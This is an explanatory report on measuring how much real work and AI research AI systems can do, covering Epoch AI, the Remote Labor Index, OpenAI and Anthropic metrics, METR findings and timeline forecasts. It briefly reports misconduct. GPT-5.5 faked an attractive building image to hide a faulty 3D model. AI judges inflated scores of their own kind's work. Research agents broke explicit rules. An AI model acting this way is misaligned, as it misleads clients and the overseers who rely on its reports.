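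In one area, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did work as good as a contractor's but not good enough for an employee. An organisation that would accept a contractor's analysis could already give this task to AI, so the date of automation depends partly on how demanding the employer is. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings.

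### Why 65% is still a failed task

Models that score 65% may be meeting the easier requirements, so the score does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work at Epoch AI, or that 65% of the time until automation has passed. In research design, for example, models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Hong and colleagues write that if a person had submitted any of these pieces of work, they would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

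AI can meet most of a task's requirements on average and still usually fail the task as a whole. If a task has 20 requirements and AI has the same independent chance p of meeting each, its chance of meeting all 20 is p²⁰.

| Average share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent. A model that misunderstands the assignment will fail many of them together, and one that understands it may meet them all, so the true chance of complete success is probably higher than the table suggests. Still, the average can rise for a long time while AI completes almost no tasks, and then a few more points can turn rare success into frequent success. In this example, AI needs an average of almost 97% to have an even chance of complete success.

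Work that falls short can still save time if correcting it is faster than doing the task from scratch, but finding the mistakes can be slow when the work looks finished. Ho's article failed this test too, since he thought rewriting it would be easier than repairing it. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will help with a task should therefore record how long the corrections take, which a rubric score does not show.

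### When AI passes a task and the task disappears

Epoch AI removed the task of making a basic chart from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one on its first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing such a task saves the staff from grading work that AI usually gets right, but it makes the average harder to interpret.

Suppose a model scores 100%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 45% on five tasks, an average of 65%. The testers then drop the task with the perfect score. The next model scores five points higher on each of the other four tasks, so it averages about 61%. The published average has fallen by about four points, even though the new model is better at every remaining task.

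If testers remove a task once AI can do it, the headline result that AI failed all the tasks is partly due to how they chose them. The result still shows that Epoch AI has work that current models cannot do to its standard, but not what fraction of the organisation's work this is. It also leaves out one task that AI can now do.

Testers can avoid the problem by still counting retired tasks as successes, or by publishing the number of retired tasks beside the average. They can also compare old and new models only on tasks that both attempted. Anyone who repeats Ho's test should do the same, because it's tempting to replace a task that AI has mastered with a harder one. The harder task helps predict what comes next, but the record should show that AI has passed the old one.

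### Paid freelance projects

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, developed the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. The index uses a fixed set of 240 freelance projects that clients have paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The total was $144,000, an average of $600 per project, so a minority of expensive projects account for much of the value.

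Human evaluators compare AI's work with a paid professional's version. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which AI's work is at least as good. A project that is nearly right earns no credit, whereas Epoch AI's average gives credit for every requirement met.

The best automation rate has risen quickly:

| Date | Best AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
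| By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The October 2025 figure comes from the launch of the index, when 40 judges assessed the work (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The weakest system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.8%.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the 2026 test of Fable 5. Evaluators had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, well above the 8.3% that second-place Claude Opus 4.8 achieved.

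Anthropic published the latest figure in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's rate. Because models differ this much, a worker who tests only one may conclude that AI can't do a task that another model could already do.

The Center for AI Safety gave AI more favourable conditions than Ho did. The AI could work on each project for up to 24 hours, using a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first then revised it. The results therefore indicate what AI can do when somebody sets it up carefully, which may be well beyond what a busy office worker gets from it in an hour.

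The center also tried to replace its human evaluators with AI, which would have made the test much cheaper. The AI judge ranked the models in the right order but scored them far too high, GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. Judging a design properly requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which AI agents do poorly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model had faults. Epoch AI found a similar bias in November, when models ranked their own work above better work by people. Human grading is slow, but for now an AI-graded test of this kind would exaggerate what AI can do.

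Fable 5.2 matched or beat professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects but did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. These results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a clear brief and requires little knowledge of the client's organisation, while an employee has to learn what colleagues consider good work. Epoch AI had also dropped a task that AI could do. The freelance index keeps all its projects, so it is the better record of progress over time. Epoch AI's tasks are closer to a permanent research job, but 11 tasks from one organisation cannot represent research jobs in general.

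### Checking Ho's forecasts for 2026

None of Ho's three forecasts for the end of 2026 can be scored yet, because the year has a few weeks left. The forecasts concern specific tasks. Hong and colleagues present their evaluation as an expansion of Ho's test but report no new attempt at those three tasks, so their results give only indirect evidence about his forecasts.

The evidence favours Ho's low probability for the article. Short research reports are one of the five areas in Epoch AI's evaluation, and no model met the employee standard in any area in November. Those models had no feedback, however, whereas Ho allowed two rounds of it. Graphs have also become less of an obstacle since February, when Claude had trouble with them, because Fable 5.1 can now usually make an acceptable basic chart.

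The website is harder to judge. Models are good at programming, but no model passed the evaluation that included interactive data tools. A model could have improved enough to reproduce GATE's calculations and still not meet Epoch AI's standard for a different tool.

Publishing an article may be the task on which AI has improved most. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes OSWorld 2.0 as a benchmark of long computer tasks that involve several programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Ho had expected any success in 2026 to be very slow. But OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark, the type of evidence he set out to avoid, and a good score on it does not show that AI would get every footnote right.

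Ho's estimates imply about a 23% chance that AI would manage at least one of the three tasks by the end of the year, if the chances were independent. They probably aren't, because a better model would help with all three, which makes the figure somewhat lower. He therefore expected AI to fail at all three, and that result would be little evidence about whether his median dates are right. A success would be more informative, because it would suggest that he had been too cautious.

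To settle the forecasts, someone would have to give the original materials to the best models available at the end of December. Ho would also have to judge the results himself, because the standard is his own.

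## How much AI research AI can do now

AI companies have far more evidence about research work than Epoch AI's small evaluation provides, because their staff use AI agents all day and the agents leave records. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI published estimates of how much of their research AI does, but they measured different things. Both companies used AI to judge the results.

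### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI described its method in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Its researchers give tasks to coding agents, which write and run programs on their own. OpenAI groups these tasks by how long it estimates a person would need to do them. An AI system then judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

In November the company published an update under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

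AI's success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Three of the rates in the table come from OpenAI's update. The other two, for technical questions and for training environments, come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
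| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

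OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition and still fail often or need a lot of help. In October, agents working alone still failed about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

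### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). Such a change could raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

Agents' overall success rate can rise without the agents improving if researchers delegate more of the work that agents already do well. For example, if researchers delegate only monitoring tasks and tasks involving code for running finished models, agents might succeed at 79% of the first kind and 25% of the second. If those rates stay the same while monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to about 47%.

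A change in the mix of tasks may have raised the success rate of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found notable growth from January to August in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work in which agents succeed most often. But researchers also began to delegate longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the rate. OpenAI's grouping of tasks by length removes some of this second effect, though tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Monthly success rates for each kind of task would show how much the agents themselves had improved.

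The 46% is also a share of delegated tasks, and some parts of research hardly appear among them. High-level planning, for example, accounted for a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August. These figures therefore don't show that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research.

OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the central ideas behind two recent models. Staff who worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) credited people with all of the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and that another's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

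Researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical. They also reflect how useful AI is to a working researcher, which doesn't show whether AI could do the job alone.

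### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of automation, which is meant to measure AI's part in all of the company's research and development. The index uses Epoch AI's automation levels, from 0 to 5. The paper's other two measurements cover the oversight of agents and the division of computing power.

By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means level 4, where people mainly supervise. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher and none was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

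凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
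4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how quickly the work changed, because the index counts a kind of task only once it reaches level 4. If many kinds of task were just below that level in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to it at about the same time. The index could also stay flat for months while AI improves a great deal within level 3. A forecaster would learn more from the full distribution over the six levels, published regularly, than from the share at level 4 or above.

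### Claude's ratings of its own work

One objection is that Claude both investigated and rated the work, so the company relied mostly on its own product for evidence of how much that product does. AI judges have rated work too highly before, as the Center for AI Safety found with its freelance projects.

Rating an automation level differs from judging quality because the rater has to establish who did what. Agents' logs provide part of the answer, but uneven records may be a more serious problem than rater bias. An agent that writes code for an afternoon leaves a detailed log, while a researcher who spends the afternoon deciding which experiment to run may leave one Slack message. Even a fair rater working from such records could overstate AI's share of the work.

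If Claude's ratings are too high by a constant amount, that affects the 26% figure more than the upward trend. The trend would also be in doubt if newer Claude models rate more generously than older ones, or if people left fewer records as agents took over more of the writing. Anthropic could check for these problems by choosing tasks at random and asking the staff who did them to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor such metrics from inside the company.

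Staff ratings also have weaknesses. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

The table compares the two companies' measurements.

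| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | Tasks that researchers gave to agents | All kinds of AI R&D work in its records |
| Question about each | Did the agent complete it alone? | How much of it does AI do? |
| Judge | An AI classifier | Claude |
| Latest result | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | 26% at level 4, none at level 5 |
| Work it may miss | Anything researchers keep for themselves | Anything that leaves few records |

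### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Neither company's figure measures how much faster research goes as a result. METR tried to find out in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. Cotra drew her conclusion about Anthropic's pace from this report. The investigators had about 11 weeks, internal benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and spending, and around 15 interviews with key staff.

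*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.) Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

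METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Staff told the investigators that AI sped up the work mainly by assisting people, and much less by doing research alone. This agrees with Anthropic's index, in which most of the work is at level 3. A company can apparently double its pace while its people still make most of the decisions, so a measured speed-up is poor evidence that AI is close to replacing them.

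In informal Slack polls in October, a few employees reported far larger effects, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company did not improve its models 12 times faster.

METR acknowledged several weaknesses. The index consists of tasks with results that are easy to verify, so it may overstate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look exceptional. Finally, Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the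 details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller acceleration. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. This comparison is less clean than METR's because the two periods overlap and Epoch AI's trend doesn't measure OpenAI's own earlier pace.

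### Two unpublished papers

Outsiders can test AI on research without access to a company's records. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues published "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents try to answer a real study's question before the study is published, so the agents cannot have seen the answer in training or find it online.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the design in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers found the authors of two unpublished AI papers and asked them to write down their main research questions. Agents running on leading models then had six days to investigate each question and write a paper, with thousands of dollars to spend on AI models and computing. The original authors reviewed the results and firmly rejected both. The team then spent more than 100 hours reading the agents'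 logs, and identified five kinds of failure:

- **Poor judgement.** The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them on the strength of low-quality or synthetic data.
- **Unused resources.** Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI models unspent and hours left before the deadline, although the agents could see their spending and had instructions to use the money.
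- **Weak responses to criticism.** The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same direction.
- **No real change of course.** They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.
- **Ignored instructions.** They broke explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

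Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could produce an acceptable paper 30% of the time, they would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time (0.7²). The logs are more informative than the two verdicts because they show how the agents failed, but they are also more open to interpretation. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, or fixed on an idea too early and couldn't use feedback.

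The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited collaborators with other views, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, and hope to add "adversarial collaborators" to the core team in future.

The evaluation also tested each model together with its scaffold, the software that organises an agent's plans, notes and reviews. A better scaffold might prevent some of the failures, such as the unspent budget, without any change to the model. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and the newest Claude models, so they are good evidence about the summer of 2026 but weaker evidence about December.

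### Training a model against the clock

Another METR test from July suggests that AI struggles even when success isn't a matter of opinion, as it was with the failed papers. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible and are ranked by time. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded improvements.

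The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a record from March 2026 as a starting point and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record the most, by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random variation in the timings.

METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce an improvement of roughly 4%, more than twice the best AI result. The human cost estimate is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about each past step. Further improvement was also hard because volunteers had already found the easier ones.

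The two contributors said most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. Someone who is good at guessing which ideas will fail can save much of that time, especially when each test uses expensive computing and a 1% gain is easy to confuse with noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

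### Results that a computer can check

AI has done far better on problems where results can be checked easily and conclusively. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Their proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Shortening a proof suits AI especially well because Lean can confirm after every cut that the argument still holds.

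The proof shows that AI can do some research that people find hard, since generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. But nobody had to decide what question to ask or what would count as an answer, because the exact statement to be proved had existed for more than 160 years.

AI agents have also done the more ordinary work of repairing and rebuilding ageing research software. OpenAI and academic partners described eight such projects, mostly in biology. In one, a program that combined 15 quality-control tools cut the running time on a large dataset from over 15 hours to under 15 minutes. In another, agents rebuilt a widely used genetics program in a new programming language. The original program supplied the correct answers for testing the new one, and their results matched in more than 99.8% of test cases.

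The agents were unreliable at judging whether the science was right. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right*, much of the researchers' work shifted from writing code to verifying it. The case studies were selected, so they show what agents can achieve but not how often they succeed.

AI has improved quickly at reproducing existing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published studies. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. An AI reproducing a study has a known result to aim for, unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations.

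### Length, checkability and judgement

Task length does not explain well where AI succeeds. At OpenAI, the success rate is 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks, but it differs by 54 points between monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models. People worked on the Riemann hypothesis for longer than on any task in OpenAI's records, and AI helped to prove it. In the shadow evaluations, the agents stopped with time and money left.

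Agents also fail some long tasks because their budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) is too small. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the number of tokens an agent needs for 289 software and security tasks with the time an expert needs. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that a task that takes an expert one minute requires thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the agent could have finished them with more tokens.

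Whether agents can check their own work is a better predictor of their success. When the institute raised the budgets, agents gained most on tasks where they could do this, for example by running code, and very little where feedback was missing or late. The proof, the rebuilt software, the reproduced studies and the failed papers all fit this pattern.

OpenAI's breakdown fits less well with the idea that AI does best at work that is easy to check. Code for running finished models can be tested, yet it has the lowest rate in the table, while communication is hard to check and has one of the highest. One possible reason is that a routine status update only has to meet a modest standard, whereas this code has to be fast and reliable inside a large existing system. Another is that OpenAI's classifier, which needs evidence of an outcome, misses many of the harder communication tasks. The speedrun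 is also an exception, because it has a clear measure of success but AI has made little progress on it.

Judgement explains these exceptions more easily, but it is only a useful explanation if we define it in advance, as choosing well between options before the results are in. If it just means whatever AI is still bad at, it will fit any result and predict nothing. The agents in the shadow evaluations chose badly when they dropped promising directions based on weak data. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at picking which ideas to pursue. In the speedrun, a bad choice wastes an expensive test.

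On this definition, checkability and judgement form a single explanation, the one that best fits the evidence. An agent that can test a thousand options quickly and cheaply doesn't need good judgement about which to try first, because the tests will rule out the bad ones. When each test is slow, expensive or ambiguous, the agent has to choose well from the start. Task length matters mainly because longer tasks usually involve more such choices.

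For each task, a forecaster can ask how soon a wrong choice would come to light and how hard it would be to try again. Someone monitoring a training run may find out within minutes that a fix has failed, while a team that chooses the wrong research direction may not know for months. The evidence suggests that AI will take over tasks like monitoring runs well before tasks like choosing research directions, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. One OpenAI researcher claimed to have a better sense than AI of which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would remain true for long.

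## Turning a trend into a date

To predict when AI will automate a task, a forecaster needs a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily and an estimate of the level it must reach before AI can do the task. Forecasters of automated research often start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Task length explains only part of why AI fails, but the time horizon has followed a regular trend, and workers can estimate how long the tasks in their own jobs take.

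### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
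2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a weak guide to whether AI can do a particular task.

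In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table adds earlier values from METR, Anson Ho's essay, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

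| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours |

The horizon grew 600-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, doubling about every 4.5 months on average.

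The 2026 values are much less certain than the earlier ones. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to tell where the model's limit was. Until the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, the time t until it reaches a required length H\* is

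t = d × log₂(H\*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. In February 2026, Ho, writing for Epoch AI, put the horizon at about six hours and assumed it would double twice a year, so d is six months. The horizon would then reach 40 hours after 2.7 doublings, or about 16 months. It would reach 160 hours, a month of work, after 4.7 doublings, or about 28 months.

Ho wrote that the horizon would be about a day by the end of 2026. Two doublings turn six hours into 24, but the horizon measures working time, so 24 hours is three working days. He guessed that his website task would take a person several days. With his inputs, AI would have close to an even chance at a task of that length by December, so his 10% estimate must depend on his other reasons. One was that GATE's calculations are numerically unstable and would need a lot of trial and error.

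For tasks that require AI to navigate a screen by sight, Ho cites a METR finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter but grow at about the same rate. Closing that gap takes 5.3 to 6.6 more doublings, which adds 32 to 40 months to any date. Publishing an article takes Ho two hours. If the horizon for such work was between 3.6 and 9 minutes in February, it will reach two hours between December 2027 and August 2028. Ho's median for this task, mid-2028, is within that range.

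The next table repeats the calculation with the November values, a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Task length | Date from Ho's inputs | Date from November 2026 values |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | June 2027 | Already reached |
| 160 hours (a working month) | June 2028 | June 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | April 2030 | July 2028 |

An error in today's horizon shifts every date by the same amount, but an error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling, so forecasts for very long tasks depend mostly on the doubling time. If the doubling time went back to six months, AI would reach the 2,000-hour task in September 2029 instead of July 2028.

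### Requiring more than 50%

Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar for work people have to rely on. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, reaching 80% on tasks of a given length takes two more doublings than reaching 50%, or about seven more months at the current rate. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has the same shape, its 80% horizon is about ten hours, and AI will reach 80% on 160-hour tasks around February 2028.

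We can extend this to higher success rates. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates. On such a curve, if the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, the odds of success on a task equal the 50% horizon divided by the task's length.

| Required success rate | Horizon for a model with a 40-hour 50% horizon | Extra wait at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | None |
| 80% | 10 hours | 7 months |
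| 90% | 4.4 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 24 months |

The last two rows follow from the assumed shape of the curve, and nobody has measured them. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. It expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trend at 50%. But commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* point out that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to rise together, have recently diverged. One suggested explanation is noise in the latest 50% estimates, which would mean that some of the recent growth at 50% is not real.

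### The AI Futures Model

Nobody knows what horizon to put into the formula for a whole occupation. The AI Futures Project had to choose one for the forecasting model it published in December 2025. The model has two stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second runs from there to superintelligence and beyond. Before superintelligence, it reaches the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

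The model relates the time horizon to effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The forecaster picks the horizon an automated coder would need and reads off the effective compute required. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows, accounting for the help AI gives its own developers. In the second stage, AI also gets better at research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, which speeds up progress further.

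The required horizon is a guess, and forecasters have revised it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. If the doubling time stays at its current value, this cut moves the forecast date less than six months earlier, because a factor of three is only about 1.6 doublings.

The forecast depends far more on whether the doubling time changes. Ten doublings at a constant 3.6 months take 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 57. In the AI Futures Model, changing the corresponding parameter can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). A constant doubling time best fitted the data up to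 March 2025, but that doesn't show it will stay constant.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, their favourite, on coding uplift. If AI makes software engineers U times as fast, they assume that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the formula becomes

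t = d × log₂((U\* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. But the current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which would delay it to between May 2029 and spring 2030. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

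All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the methods use the same simulation except for how they set the requirement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models. The final forecasts, which also reflect the forecasters' own judgement, differed widely.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
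|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project said its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model for *AI 2027* did. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder has since moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August.

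The largest change came in November, after METR's investigation at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

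The forecasters reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI sped up progress 1.7 times by November, and the median date in those runs was February 2027.

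The last method deserves the least confidence. In a typical run that survives this filter, AI's research taste was already as good as a median human researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, or with what OpenAI's staff said about who came up with their ideas. When the forecasters also required runs to show a modest speed-up in May, to match what they believed had happened, the dates moved later. They have not worked out why the original model was wrong.

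The simpler extrapolations are not independent either, because several rely on about a year of data from Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from judging how convincing those data are. Naam mentions that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7 and the November dates are too early.

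### A model with eight parameters

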